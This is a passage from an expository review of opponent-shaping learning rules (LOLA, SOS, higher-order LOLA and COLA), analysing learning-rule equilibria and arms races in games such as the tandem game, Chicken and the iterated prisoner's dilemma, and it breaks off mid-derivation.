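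LOLA is also limited by its short horizon. A LOLA agent considers only one opponent update, so it cannot plan a sacrifice that would benefit it only after the opponent had learned for many steps. The extortioner of the previous section, by contrast, profits because its opponent keeps learning for a long time and gives in a little more with each update. Raising the look-ahead rate makes the imagined step longer, but the Taylor expansion is accurate only for short steps. LOLA-DiCE can simulate several steps in sequence, but this requires more computation and, as Liu and colleagues found, introduces more bias.

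Finally, LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner. In self-play this is false for both agents, since each is trying to shape the other. They still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but in some other games LOLA agents move away from equilibria where naive learners would have stayed. An agent of order 2 would account for the opponent trying to shape it, but it requires third derivatives. Foerster and colleagues also tried one, though only with exact returns.

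## The first test for an arms race, 2018

Foerster and colleagues built a second-order LOLA agent and had it play against LOLA to test whether LOLA would lead to an arms race toward ever higher orders of opponent shaping.

### The second-order update

A LOLA agent in player 1's position expects its opponent to take the step η · ∇₂V₂. A second-order agent expects the step that a LOLA agent would take in player 2's position. If both look-ahead rates are η, that step is

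Δθ₂ = η · [∇₂V₂ + η · (∇₂∇₁V₁) · ∇₁V₂].

The second term in the brackets is the opponent's own attempt to shape player 1. As before, player 1 adds (∇₁Δθ₂) · ∇₂V₁ to its naive gradient. Because ∇₂∇₁V₁ is already a second derivative, differentiating it with respect to θ₁ produces a third derivative.

For example, let player 1 control x and player 2 control y, with returns V₁ = xy and V₂ = xy − x²/2. The players start at x = 1 and y = 0, and the look-ahead rate is 0.5. A naive player 2 would raise y by 0.5x, so a LOLA agent in player 1's position expects each extra unit of x to add 0.5 to y. A LOLA agent in player 2's position would raise y by only 0.25x + 0.25y, because a higher y encourages player 1 to raise x, and a large x reduces player 2's return. A second-order agent in player 1's position anticipates this smaller step, so it expects half as much influence over y, and its gradient is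 0.25, compared with 0.5 for LOLA.

Third derivatives are hard to estimate from sampled play, so Foerster and colleagues used only the exact version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With five parameters per player, there are 125 third derivatives of this kind, and they could compute all of them from the formula for the return.

### Learning rules as moves in a game

The table gives the average returns per round, with the row player's own return first. The step size was 0.5.

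| Own learning rule | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46, −1.46 | −1.17, −1.14 | not reported |

One version of the paper leaves the result for second-order LOLA against a naive learner blank. The figure of −1.46 comes from another.

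We can read this table as a game in which each player picks a learning rule before training starts and its payoff is the return in the corresponding cell. The key quantity is how much a player gains by switching rules while the other player's rule stays the same.

| Opponent's rule | Switch | Change in own return |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive to LOLA | −1.28 − (−1.99) = +0.71 |
| Naive | LOLA to second-order | −1.46 − (−1.28) = −0.18 |
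| LOLA | Naive to LOLA | −1.04 − (−1.54) = +0.50 |
| LOLA | LOLA to second-order | −1.17 − (−1.04) = −0.13 |

LOLA is the best of the three replies to both a naive learner and another LOLA learner. Two players who both choose LOLA are therefore at a Nash equilibrium of this game, so the arms race stops at order 1.

The switch from naive learning to LOLA also benefits the other player. A naive opponent's return rises by 0.45 and a LOLA opponent's by 0.24. Against the naive learner, LOLA takes the larger share of the gains, but its return of −1.28 is still below the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation, so in that sense it does not exploit the naive learner here. But moving up to second order against LOLA lowers the return of the player who switches by 0.13 and the opponent's by 0.10.

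Two LOLA agents come within 0.04 of the payoff for mutual cooperation. A second-order agent could have gained more than that only by exploiting its opponent. This was possible in principle, since one player can average up to −0.5 while the other still gets −2. Instead, the second-order agent earned slightly less than its LOLA opponent, even though only the second-order agent was right about its opponent's order. Foerster and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a better forecast of the next learning step helps little when the final return depends on a long series of steps. The result fits poorly with the Cooperative AI Foundation's later description of higher-order LOLA as able to shape LOLA agents reliably.

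### How strong is the evidence?

The case for the first step, from naive learning to LOLA, is fairly good. The gains of 0.71 and 0.50 are large, and separate work also found naive learning unstable. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) let learning rules evolve and found that learners who pursue only their own payoff are unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. However, its alternatives to selfish learning did not include LOLA, which is itself selfish.

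The case for stopping at LOLA is weaker. It rests on a difference in return of 0.13, for which "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" gives neither error bars nor the number of runs. In the main experiment, which used 50 training runs, the returns of LOLA pairs had a standard deviation of 0.19. If the second-order experiment had the same spread and the same number of runs, the difference would be about 3.4 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. With ten runs it would be about 1.5, and chance could easily account for it.

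The test's use of a single step size also matters. *COLA* later reported that pairs of higher-order LOLA agents defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma at a look-ahead rate of 0.03 and diverge at a rate of 1. LOLA agents also defect at the low rate. The ranking of the learning rules by payoff could therefore well change with the step size, and we can't learn how from a single setting.

We also don't know how two second-order agents fare against each other. This doesn't affect the equilibrium between two LOLA agents, because one player deviating alone can't produce a match between two second-order agents. But if two second-order agents each got more than −1.14, neither would gain by dropping back to LOLA or to naive learning, so the game would have another equilibrium, with both players at order 2. That equilibrium could be worse than the first. At −1.10 each, for example, both players would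 do better if they both used LOLA, but neither would gain by switching alone.

The paper's abstract describes LOLA as robust against exploitation by "higher order gradient-based methods", but the experiment included only one such method. Players can skip orders, so an agent of order 3 or 4 might do better against LOLA even though order 2 does worse. (The general recursion for these orders came later.) An equilibrium also depends on which alternatives the players may choose from. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) illustrates this with pricing algorithms, where the players choose a pretrained strategy and a learning rate. One type of strategy with a learning rate of 0.5 was in equilibrium at first. When the players could choose from a finer set of rates between 0.3 and 0.7, no strategy of that type remained in equilibrium, although a player still lost little by using one.

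Finally, the test used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which LOLA does unusually well. In games where two LOLA agents do badly together, each has more to gain from switching to a different learning rule.

Foerster and colleagues called the results encouraging but said that proving LOLA dominant among all gradient-based rules was beyond the scope of the paper. They also noted that all the rules they compared take small steps along a local gradient, whereas an adversary could search globally for behaviour that exploits a LOLA learner. They reasoned that since LOLA is a way to exploit a naive learner, there should in principle be a way to exploit LOLA, unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium strategy. Lu and colleagues found such an exploit in 2022.

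### Efficient learning equilibrium

The idea that learning rules themselves should be in equilibrium is older than LOLA. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) objected to the usual practice of studying only what happens when every player uses the same learning rule. That practice makes sense for people, who are built alike, but artificial agents come from different designers, who can each choose a different rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore treated the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers.

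In their definition, two learning rules form a learning equilibrium if neither player can raise its long-run average payoff by switching to any other rule, whatever the payoffs of the underlying game turn out to be. The players don't know these payoffs at the start. An *efficient* learning equilibrium adds a time limit. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there must be a number of rounds T with two properties:

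- After T rounds, each player averages at least its payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, minus ε.
- If a player switches rules at any point, then T rounds later the switch has raised its average payoff by at most ε, except with probability δ.

T may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of actions. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted this limit because it is hardly irrational to deviate if doing so benefits the agent for an exponentially long time before it backfires.

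They proved that such an equilibrium always exists for two players who can see each other's actions and payoffs. The proof gives an algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 plays C, C, D, D in the first four rounds and player 2 plays C, D, C, D, so both see every outcome once. The players then compute a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game and play it from then on. If one player departs from the plan, the other stops pursuing its own payoff and minimises the deviator's.

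The difficult part is punishing a deviator while some of the game's payoffs are still unknown. The punisher assumes that every outcome it has not yet seen is the worst possible for the deviator, and plays its best strategy on that assumption. Either the deviator does as badly as expected, or the players reach a new outcome and the punisher learns its payoffs. With k actions per player there are only k² outcomes to learn, so the deviator cannot avoid punishment for long.

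In the prisoner's dilemma, however, two agents that follow this algorithm explore for four rounds and then defect forever, and neither can gain by changing its learning rule. An arms race can therefore end at a stable point that is as bad as naive learning. Brafman and Tennenholtz also define a version that maximises the players' total payoff, with side payments where necessary. In the prisoner's dilemma, this version leads to cooperation without payments, because both players gain equally.

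An efficient learning equilibrium must withstand every possible deviation in every game of a given class, while Foerster and colleagues tested two deviations in one game. They acknowledge that there is no proof that LOLA meets this standard, but argue that the earlier algorithm requires players to compute the game's Nash equilibria, which is infeasible in a game like Go. Brafman and Tennenholtz's agents watch for a departure from the agreed algorithm and punish it. A LOLA agent may learn a policy that punishes defection, but it has no response to an opponent that changes its learning rule, so an opponent might gain by switching to a cleverer one.

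The existence result fails when players cannot see each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games that look identical to player 1. In the first, the only equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 6 and player 2 a payoff of 9. In the second, the only equilibrium gives them 1 and 500. When the players are in the first game, player 2 can act as though they were in the second. Player 1 then plays accordingly, which raises player 2's payoff from 9 to 10 and cuts player 1's from 6 to 1. LOLA also relies on knowing the opponent's rewards, so the same kind of pretence might work against it.

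### What principals should choose

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, apply the idea to principals, the people or organisations that deploy learning agents to act for them. The agents play the base game. In the learning game, the principals simultaneously submit learning algorithms and receive the rewards that their agents accumulate. Learning games usually have many equilibria, so principals who choose independently may end up with a poor combination of algorithms. Clifton and Riché propose that principals aim for a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium, one that maximises an agreed measure of total welfare, such as the sum of the payoffs.

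They designed a family of algorithms in this spirit, called learning tit-for-tat. Each agent learns a policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards. At the end of each episode, it tests statistically whether the other agent is learning to do the same. If the other agent fails, the first agent minimises that agent's reward for an episode. They also built an exploiter, which simulates this test and acts selfishly whenever it expects to pass.

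A principal has to decide how strict to make the test. Clifton and Riché ran every combination of three levels of strictness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 4,000 rounds, letting player 2 choose between learning tit-for-tat and the exploiter. Four of the results determine the equilibrium, with player 1's payoff first:

| Player 1's choice | Player 2: strict tit-for-tat | Player 2: exploiter expecting a lenient test |
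|---|---|---|
| **Lenient tit-for-tat** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.41, −0.98 |
| **Strict tit-for-tat** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |

The best replies form a cycle. If player 1 is lenient, player 2 does best with the exploiter. Player 1 then does better being strict, which makes honest tit-for-tat better for player 2, and against that player 1 does better being lenient again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, player 1 is lenient 88% of the time and player 2 uses the exploiter 12% of the time. So a race between learning rules need not settle on one rule or escalate forever. Two of the four steps are uncertain because they depend on differences of 0.07 and 0.08, while the standard errors are as large as 0.1.

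By the end of the 4,000 rounds, every combination had settled into mutual cooperation, with payoffs of about −1 each. The exploiter made all its gains while the agents were still learning, so someone who looked only at the final payoffs would conclude that exploitation brings no benefit. Foerster and colleagues gave their main results as returns at the end of training. If they did the same in their table of learning rules, the table leaves out whatever a second-order agent might gain during training.

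Research on pricing algorithms has found that the equilibrium can depend on whether the measure of success counts what algorithms earn during training or only their final payoffs. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), two firms' algorithms reach the same competitive prices whatever their learning rates, so a firm can gain from its choice of rate only through the profits it makes before reaching those prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) compares the two measures in a game where designers choose their learners' parameters. The equilibrium learning rate was 0.22 under both measures, but the other two parameters were very different. The paper argues that judging algorithms by their final payoffs makes sense only if they train together and their designers don't care what they earn during training, which already assumes that the designers are cooperating.

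## When two shapers harm each other, 2018 to 2022

Foerster and colleagues looked for an arms race in the prisoner's dilemma, where two LOLA agents do well together. Letcher and colleagues soon found a game, simple enough to work through by hand, in which two LOLA agents both end up worse off than two naive learners would. An arms race could therefore harm both agents from its first step, the one from naive learning (order 0) to LOLA (order 1).

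### Differentiable games and stable fixed points

Letcher and colleagues work with differentiable games, in which each player controls some real-valued parameters and tries to minimize a loss (a return with its sign reversed). Each loss may depend on all the players' parameters and only needs to have continuous second derivatives. The repeated prisoner's dilemma with memory-one policies fits this definition, as does a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to distinguish it from real data.

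For two players with losses L¹ and L², let ξ be the list of both players' own gradients:

ξ = (∇₁L¹, ∇₂L²).

Two naive learners with joint parameters θ make the update θ ← θ − αξ. A fixed point is one where ξ = 0, so naive learners that start there stay there.

Letcher and colleagues distinguish desirable fixed points from undesirable ones using H, the matrix of derivatives of ξ. Its diagonal blocks describe how each player's gradient changes with that player's own parameters, and its off-diagonal blocks describe how that gradient changes with the other player's parameters. A fixed point is stable if H is positive semi-definite there, meaning that vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every vector v. It is a strict saddle if H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part. With one player and an invertible H, the stable fixed points are local minima.

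Some Nash equilibria are poor places for a learning rule to stop. Suppose player 1 controls x, player 2 controls y, and both have the loss xy. At (0, 0) neither player can improve alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 keeps raising x while player 2 keeps lowering y, both losses fall without limit. The eigenvalues of H are 1 and −1, so the point is a strict saddle, which a good learning rule should leave.

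### Why LOLA leaves an equilibrium

In this notation, two LOLA agents replace ξ in their update with

LOLA = (I − αH_o)ξ − αχ.

H_o is the matrix H with its diagonal blocks set to zero. Letcher and colleagues use the same number α for the learning rate and the look-ahead rate, and they include the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped. The first part, (I − αH_o)ξ, is LookAhead, the rule that predicts the opponent's next step without trying to influence it. The second part contains the shaping term χ. For player 1, χ is

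(∇₁∇₂L²) · ∇₂L¹,

the same product as in the original LOLA update, written with losses instead of returns.

At a fixed point ξ is zero, so the LookAhead part vanishes, but the shaping term may not. ξ = 0 means that neither player's loss changes with its *own* parameters, while the shaping term contains ∇₂L¹, which measures how player 1's loss changes with *player 2's* parameters. At most equilibria player 1 would still like player 2 to behave differently, so a LOLA agent keeps trying to change its opponent's behavior and moves away from the equilibrium, even if it is already doing as well as it can against that opponent.

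### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents on a tandem bicycle, facing in opposite directions. One pushes the pedals with force x and the other with force y, and negative numbers mean pedalling backwards. To move together they need x to be close to −y, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x and L² = (x + y)² − 2y.

Both players' own gradients equal 2(x + y − 1), so every point with x + y = 1 is a fixed point. All of them are stable, because H has the entry 2 in all four places and is positive semi-definite. The average of the two losses is (x + y)² − (x + y), which is 0 at these points. (The players could do better together. At x + y = 0.5 the average loss would be −0.25, but each would then gain by pedalling harder.)

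Suppose two LOLA agents start at the fixed point (0.5, 0.5) with α = 0.1. Player 1 predicts that each extra unit of x will make player 2 lower y by 0.2 on its next step. Player 1's loss rises with y at a rate of 2, so it expects each extra unit of x to reduce its loss by 0.4, and it raises x by 0.04. Player 2 reasons in the same way and raises y by 0.04. Each expected the other to give way, but both raised their own values, so x + y is now 1.08. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

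The shaping term is 4(x + y) for each player, and the full LOLA gradient is

2 · [(1 − 4α)(x + y) − (1 − 2α)].

It vanishes when

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α),

which is 4/3 for α = 0.1. The average loss there is 16/9 − 4/3 = 4/9. Both players always make the same update, so x − y never changes, and each player's loss ends up exactly 4/9 higher than it would have been with two naive learners from the same starting point. A smaller α reduces the damage but slows learning down. At α = 1/4 or more, the agents don't settle at all.

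Exact LOLA and the original LOLA update also overshoot:

| Both agents use (α = 0.1) | x + y | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning or LookAhead | 1 | 0 |
| Original LOLA | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Exact LOLA | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| LOLA with the dropped term restored | 1.33 | 0.44 |

So the failure doesn't come from a crude approximation. It might happen because each agent wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner, an explanation that *COLA* later tested.

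The same tactic works very well against an opponent that really is naive. If player 1 uses LOLA and player 2 is a naive learner, x + y settles at 1.125. From then on, x rises and y falls by 0.025 with every update. The LOLA agent's loss falls by 0.05 per update and the naive learner's rises by 0.05, with no limit. Each player therefore does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever rule the other uses, but both lose when both choose LOLA, so the choice between the rules is itself a prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment by Foerster and colleagues, by contrast, each switch from naive learning to LOLA raised both players' returns.

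### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues wanted a learning rule that would keep LOLA's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and avoid its overshooting in the tandem game. Their solution, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), gives the shaping term a weight p between 0 and 1:

ξ_p = (I − αH_o)ξ − p · αχ.

Setting p = 0 gives LookAhead, and p = 1 gives LOLA. Any constant p large enough to be useful would move the agents off the equilibrium, so SOS recalculates p before each update as the smaller of two numbers, p₁ and p₂.

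The first number stops the shaping term from reversing the direction of learning. Write ξ₀ for the LookAhead gradient, and ⟨u, v⟩ for the inner product of two vectors, which is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. If ⟨−αχ, ξ₀⟩ is not negative, shaping does not oppose LookAhead and p₁ = 1. Otherwise

p₁ = min{1, −a‖ξ₀‖² / ⟨−αχ, ξ₀⟩},

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, shaping can cancel at most half of the movement in LookAhead's direction.

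The second number, p₂, makes shaping fade out near a fixed point. It equals ‖ξ‖² when the length of ξ is below a threshold b, and 1 otherwise.

In the tandem game, take α = 0.1, a = b = 0.5 and x + y = 1.2. Each player's LookAhead gradient is 0.32 and its shaping term is −0.48. LOLA adds the two, which gives −0.16, so both agents push harder. SOS multiplies the shaping term by p₁ = 1/3, which gives 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16, so both agents ease off. At x + y = 1.1, the second rule determines p and lowers it to 0.08.

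Letcher and colleagues prove three things about SOS, all for a sufficiently small α:

- If SOS starts close enough to a stable fixed point, it converges to that point.
- If SOS converges at all, it converges to a fixed point of the game.
- From random starting points near a strict saddle, SOS has probability zero of converging to the saddle.

The first proof relies on the choice of p₂. Near a fixed point, p equals ‖ξ‖², which is zero at the point, as is its first derivative. The shaping term therefore doesn't affect the linear approximation that determines whether small deviations shrink, so SOS has the same stability there as LookAhead. Most of the paper's work is in proving that LookAhead is stable in every differentiable game.

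These guarantees require H to be invertible at the fixed point, which it isn't in the tandem game, where the fixed points form a line, though one can check convergence there directly. They also don't ensure that the fixed point is a good one. In the prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues set b at 0.1 so that shaping would not fade out near poor fixed points. The limit on α also matters. In the experiments of *COLA*, SOS diverged in the tandem game at a rate of 1. The same paper proves that in the zero-sum game with losses xy and −xy, both LOLA and SOS diverge at every rate above 1.

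SOS did well in experiments at moderate rates. In 300 runs of the tandem game, its average loss was 0 and LOLA's was 4/9, matching the calculation. SOS recovered even when it started from the points where LOLA settles. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both methods mostly learned tit-for-tat and had almost identical losses. Two other methods designed for stable learning, Consensus Optimisation and Symplectic Gradient Adjustment, mostly defected.

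A third experiment trained generative adversarial networks to reproduce data in several separate clusters. LOLA and SOS both learned all the clusters, and LOLA was faster at first. But after 8,000 to 10,000 updates, LOLA often moved away from the correct solution, while SOS stayed there. Letcher and colleagues suggest that LOLA's updates were still aimed at exploiting its opponent, as the tandem game would lead us to expect.

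### Would anyone choose the stable rule?

Two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents in the tandem game. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) had a LOLA agent play an SOS agent in 100 runs, with a learning rate and look-ahead rate of 0.1. The LOLA agent exploited the SOS agent, and LOLA was the better choice whichever rule the other player used. Hutter concludes that we should expect designers to choose LOLA unless they coordinate.

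The original form of SOS assumes some coordination, since it uses one value of p for all players and calculates it from everyone's gradients. Hutter used a variant in which each player calculates its own p. SOS therefore suits one designer training several networks together, or several designers who have agreed on a rule, but it doesn't remove the incentive to shape an opponent that holds back.

### Chicken

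Chicken, unlike the tandem game, has a natural worst outcome. With the payoffs that Lu and colleagues used, players who both go straight lose 100 each. A player gains by going straight only if the other swerves more than 99% of the time, so naive learners soon become cautious. Two naive learners playing each other averaged a payoff of about 0.

Two LOLA agents averaged a payoff of −85.96. The two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the agents crashed about 86% of the time. Lu and colleagues observed that after a single update from most random policies, a LOLA agent goes straight with high probability to make its opponent swerve. This worked against a naive learner, with LOLA averaging 0.94 and the naive learner −0.97, but when both agents use LOLA, they both keep going straight and crash.

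A calculation shows why the agents commit so quickly. Suppose each agent's parameter is the log-odds of going straight, and both agents go straight half the time. The naive gradient of an agent's return is then −12.25, which pushes it strongly towards swerving. With a look-ahead rate of η, the version of LOLA that Letcher and colleagues use adds 156.25η. About half of this comes from shaping, since the agent expects that going straight more will make its opponent swerve more. The rest comes from prediction, since the opponent's gradient already points towards swerving. Once η exceeds about 0.08, the total is positive and pushes the agent towards going straight.

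At η = 0.5, the total is about 66. If the learning rate is also 0.5, one update raises the log-odds to 33, and the chance of swerving falls below one in a hundred trillion. The gradients are then practically zero, so the agents can't learn their way back.

This calculation uses the Taylor expansion, which treats the opponent's response as linear. But an opponent that already swerves almost every time can't swerve much more often. The exact version of LOLA accounts for this, and its gradient at the same point is only about 0.5. *COLA* compared the two versions at a look-ahead rate of 0.5 and found that Taylor LOLA crashed while exact LOLA swerved. Chicken was the only game in that paper where the two versions behaved differently.

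But the expansion is probably only part of the explanation. The exact gradient is small but still points towards going straight. Lu and colleagues also write their LOLA update without the expansion, and their agents crashed. Their higher learning rate of 1 may be responsible, or their code may have differed from their formula.

SOS also crashed in *COLA*'s experiments, although it was designed to prevent arrogant behaviour. Hutter found the same with Taylor versions of both rules at high look-ahead rates, and explains that SOS fails because it keeps the update aligned with LookAhead, not with the naive gradient. When both agents are going straight, the naive gradient points towards swerving, but LookAhead may not, because it predicts that the opponent is about to swerve. In the example above, LookAhead's gradient is −12.25 + 76.56η, which is about +26 at η = 0.5. The two updates that SOS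 mixes, LookAhead and LOLA, then both point towards a crash, so no value of p can help. The convergence theorems don't rule this out, because they apply only to small rates.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to LOLA's gradient. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament that included a milder version of Chicken, in which the players get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. They scaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest any method got against a copy of itself and 1 was the highest. Naive learners scored 0.85 in Chicken and LOLA agents scored 0.52. LOLA did better in the prisoner's dilemma, scoring 0.43 to the naive learners' 0.03.

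M-FOS and SHAPER, which learn to shape an opponent by training over many of its updates, had the two lowest scores in Chicken. Each earned about 3.9 per round against a naive learner, but against each other they earned 0.06 and 0.26, so they must have crashed in most rounds. Lee and colleagues suggest that both had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners.

### Raising the look-ahead rate

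A designer who wants an advantage over another LOLA agent can raise the look-ahead rate instead of moving to a higher order, since this also makes the agent shape its opponent more strongly. Hutter tested whether raising the rate leads to a separate arms race. In his set-up, the agents play a single round, but each can predict how the other will act against it and respond to that prediction. In Chicken, the agents got 30 each if both swerved and −30 each if both went straight. If only one swerved, it got 0 and the other got 40. The table gives the row player's average payoff after 1,000 updates, with exact LOLA on both sides.

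| Own look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

If both players start at a rate of 1, either can gain about 10 points by moving to 3, and the other then loses about 13. Once both are at 3, neither gains by changing, and a player that goes on to 10 or 30 gets almost nothing. Hutter's explanation is that a very high rate makes the forecast of the opponent's behaviour too inaccurate to be useful.

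This race therefore stops after one step, at least among the four rates that Hutter tried. Both players then get about 21 points. Given error margins of nearly 4 points, that is no better than the 22.5 they got at a rate of 1, and it is well below the 30 they would get if both swerved. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a rate of 3 gained no advantage over one with a rate of 1, and both earned more than 29 of the 30 points that mutual cooperation would give. All of these agents are of order 1, so mutual shaping can harm both players even without a higher-order agent. Whether it helps or harms them depends on the game and the look-ahead rate.

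## Higher-order LOLA and its limit, 2022

A designer can raise the order instead of the look-ahead rate, and so can the opponent's designer. *COLA* examines what happens if both keep raising it. If each higher order changed an agent's behaviour less than the one before, the behaviour would approach a limit, at which each agent would be right about how the other learns.

### The recursion

Write h₁ⁿ and h₂ⁿ for the updates that two agents of order n make to their parameters. An agent of order n + 1 expects its opponent to make the update of order n. Written with losses, as in the previous section, higher-order LOLA (HOLA) is the sequence

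h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α · ∇₁[L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)]

h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −α · ∇₂[L²(θ₁ + h₁ⁿ, θ₂)],

where α is again both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate. If the agents expect no movement at all, the formula gives naive learning, which is order 0. Order 1 is exact LOLA. Since h₂ⁿ itself depends on θ₁, the gradient includes player 1's influence on the opponent's update, and each new order requires one more derivative of the losses.

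Two agents of the same order are always wrong about each other, because both make the update hⁿ and both expect hⁿ⁻¹. *COLA* calls a pair of update functions f₁ and f₂ consistent if this error is zero everywhere, so that for all θ₁ and θ₂

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α · ∇₁[L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α · ∇₂[L²(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)].

The paper proves that if the HOLA updates approach a limit as n grows, and their gradients with respect to the other player's parameters do too, then the limit is consistent. Going up one order means applying the same operation to the previous pair of updates. At the limit, applying it again leaves the updates unchanged, as the two equations require, so an agent would behave no differently at a higher order. The gradients must converge as well because the operation differentiates the expected update.

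### The tandem game, order by order

Nothing guarantees that the limit exists. *COLA* shows this with the tandem game, in which two naive learners settle at x + y = 1 and two LOLA agents push too hard. At α = 1, the update of order n is the same for both players:

2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y).

At x + y = 0, the agents push forwards by 2, 6, 14 and 30 at orders 0 to 3. The push roughly doubles with each order, so it does not converge to a limit.

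The definitions also let us calculate what happens at other rates. In the tandem game every HOLA update has the form c − d · (x + y). The number d measures how far an agent backs off when the other pushes one unit harder. At order 0, both c and d equal 2α. Putting this form into the recursion gives the values for the next order:

d_next = 2α(1 − d)²

c_next = 2α(1 − c(1 − d)).

Two agents of the same order settle at x + y = c/d, where the update is zero. Their average loss there is (x + y)² − (x + y).

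| Order of both agents | x + y at α = 0.1 | Average loss | x + y at α = 0.3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (exact LOLA) | 1.313 | 0.41 | 4.75 | 17.81 |
| 2 | 1.122 | 0.14 | 0.719 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 1.190 | 0.23 | 3.158 | 6.81 |
| 4 | 1.164 | 0.19 | 0.820 | −0.15 |
| Limit | 1.171 | 0.20 | 1.422 | 0.60 |

Agents of odd order push too hard, and agents of even order partly correct for this. A LOLA agent, which is order 1, expects a naive opponent that will back off a good deal, so it pushes. An order-2 agent expects a LOLA opponent that will back off less, so it has less to gain by pushing. An order-3 agent expects an order-2 opponent, which is more accommodating than a LOLA agent, so it pushes again. At α = 0.3, the difference between odd and even orders is so large that two order-2 agents do better than two naive learners, while two order-3 agents do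 far worse.

In the limit, d no longer changes from one order to the next. Solving for it gives a resting point of

x + y = (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2

and an average loss of exactly 2α. Near the limit, each new order multiplies the remaining error in d by −(√(1 + 8α) − 1). The error shrinks only if √(1 + 8α) is less than 2, so the recursion converges when α is below 3/8. At α = 0.5, the update alternates forever between 1 at odd orders and −(x + y) at even ones.

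We can check this calculation against the measurements in *COLA*, which measures each order's inconsistency as the squared gap between the two sides of the consistency equations, averaged over random values of x and y between −1 and 1. For an agent of order n, the gap is the difference between the updates of orders n and n + 1. The table gives the calculated value first and the reported value second. I have divided out α to match the paper's scale.

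| α | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 / 128 | 512 / 512 | 131,072 / 131,072 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 / 12.81 | 13.3 / 14.05 | 13.3 / 12.35 |
| 0.3 | 2.54 / 2.61 | 2.09 / 2.05 | 0.59 / 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 / 0.08 | 0.009 / 0.009 | 0.000002 / 0.000002 |

The agreement is close, though the figures in the middle column, which the paper labels as order 3, fit order 2 at every rate. The measurements also support the threshold of 3/8, since inconsistency falls as the order rises at a rate of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

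### Does moving up pay?

So far both agents have had the same order. An arms race depends on what one agent gains by moving to a higher order alone, and we can calculate this for the tandem game with the same formulas. When the agents have different orders, x + y settles between their two resting points. The player with the higher resting point then keeps pushing forwards, while the other backs off by the same amount. As a result, the first player's loss falls with every update and the second player's rises, indefinitely.

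At α = 0.1, LOLA has the highest resting point of any order, so it beats every other order. Against an agent of order 2, the LOLA agent's loss falls by about 0.026 per update. It also beats an agent that uses the infinite-order limit, by about 0.019 per update.

The order-2 agent loses even though it predicts its opponent's update exactly. It predicts that a LOLA agent will back off by only 0.128 for each extra unit of force, so its best response for the next step is to push less, accommodating an opponent that backs off so little. The LOLA agent wrongly predicts that its opponent will back off by 0.2 per unit, so it pushes more and does better over many steps.

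With this rate, the race in the tandem game stops at order 1, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma experiment of Foerster and colleagues. But in the tandem game, two LOLA agents do worse than two agents of any other order. If both designers agreed to use the limit of higher-order LOLA, they would cut the damage from 0.41 to 0.20, though either could then gain by switching back to LOLA. Consistency only ensures that an agent correctly predicts a partner using the same rule, so it doesn't protect the agent from a partner using a different one.

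If both players keep moving to higher orders, the outcome depends on the look-ahead rate. In the tandem game, successive orders converge when the rate is below 3/8, to a point where both players are somewhat worse off than naive learners. The orders fluctuate when the rate is just above 3/8 and diverge when it is 1.

### A shortcut that leads elsewhere

For a few years the infinite-order limit seemed to have a simple formula. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, wanted a version of gradient descent suited to two players. Ordinary gradient descent replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation and adds a penalty for moving far. A straight line can't represent how one player's move affects what the other should do, so they added a term for the interaction between the two moves. Each step of their method, CGD, is the Nash equilibrium of this small approximate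 game. In the notation of the previous section, with ξ for the players' own gradients and H_o for the interaction between them, the step is

−α · (I + αH_o)⁻¹ · ξ.

If α is small enough, we can expand the inverse as a series:

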